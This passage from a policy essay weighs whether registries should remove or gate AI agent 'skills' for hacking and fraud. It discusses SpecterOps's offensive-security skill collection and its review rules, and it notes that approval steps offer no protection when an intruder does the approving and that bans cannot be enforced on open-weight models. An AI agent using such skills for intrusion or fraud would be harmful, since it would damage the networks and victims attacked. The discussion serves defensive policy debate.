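Prosecuting skill authors would probably not reduce the supply much. Police would have to identify people who each posted a single skill under a username, possibly from a country that doesn't cooperate, and copies would stay in circulation after a conviction. Prosecution is more useful against someone who sells harmful skills and supports the buyers, because payments and messages are good evidence of intent.

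### What removal would take from defenders

SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks on its clients' networks, publishes some of its know-how as skills. The collection had 79 skills in August 2026, covering both ordinary software work and offensive work such as reconnaissance and simulating an intruder. In *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft*, Hopper (2026) says that SpecterOps exists to "demystify adversary tradecraft" and has long done so through free tools, research and training. Hopper presents skills as another way to share that knowledge with defenders and with the testers who play the attacker.

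Hopper's rules for the collection require someone who understands the subject to review and take responsibility for each skill, even if an AI model drafted it. Reviewers must consider both usefulness and risk, and each skill must state what it requires and when a person has to approve a step. Contributors must report sensitive details of software flaws privately. The company wants the skills to leave important decisions to practitioners, and it avoids tying the skills to any one model.

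These rules make sense for quality, but they don't control who downloads the skills. Hopper doesn't discuss what an intruder might do with them. An approval step protects a client's network when a professional does the approving, but an intruder can approve anything. Skills that work with many models also work with open-weight ones, where developers can't enforce bans.

The argument against publishing is strongest for collections as good as this one. Skills seem to help most when they contain expertise the model lacks, so 79 skills that specialists have written and maintained should help a novice intruder more than hundreds that hobbyists generated in minutes. But that help may be small, since expert notes made no clear difference to an agent solving security puzzles in Chacko and colleagues' experiment. Withholding the skills would also take them away from SpecterOps's customers and competitors,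 not only from criminals.

Removing a skill would hurt some defenders more than others. SpecterOps could keep using its skills privately, as could any large firm that writes its own, but a small security team that relies on free tools would have to do without. Rapid7 made the same point when it defended publishing exploits in Metasploit. Experienced attackers also write their own skills, as the Russian espionage group did, and only novices need to download them. Removing a good hacking skill would therefore mostly affect small defenders and novice attackers. Nobody has measured how much either group depends on such skills.

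A registry could also release a hacking skill only on request. Jiang and colleagues already review each request for their collection of harmful skills, and Liu and colleagues ask people who want their full malicious samples for an institutional affiliation and a stated purpose. This would keep out casual novices while still serving many testers. But it takes staff time, favours people with institutional affiliations, and works only until someone with access posts a copy, as insiders did with the Conti manual and LockBit's ransomware builder.

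Fraud skills involve little of this trade-off, and the few people who study them could ask for access. Registries could remove fraud skills first with almost no harm to defenders, without waiting to learn how much hacking skills help novices.
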